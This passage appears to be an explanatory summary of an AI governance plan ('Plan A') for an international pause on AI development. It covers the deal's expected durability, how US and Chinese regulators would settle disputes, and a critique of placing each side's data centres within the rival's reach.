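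Plan A also allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but doubts that a deal would last. One author estimates a 50 percent chance that it breaks down or gets significantly worse within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a deal would have a one in eight chance of surviving thirty years intact. Plan A therefore prefers using the time to develop better AI researchers over Plan S, its name for the complete halt that MIRI wants, though it still considers Plan S a serious alternative.

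The plan says much less about how governments would settle a disagreement like the one between A and B. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, cites a scene in which Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives in. The critique argues that an agreement should replace such contests with rules. The plan's authors reply that open research and a threat to both sides' compute would still be better than the present situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure.

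That threat to compute creates a further problem when the parties have different motives. Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to stop the other from seizing them, so neither could race ahead with the compute it had built up. But according to the critique, a country whose economy depended less on AI might gain from destroying everyone's chips. It could end the deal for that reason and blame an unsafe training run, and the parties would have no agreed way to decide whether it was telling the truth.
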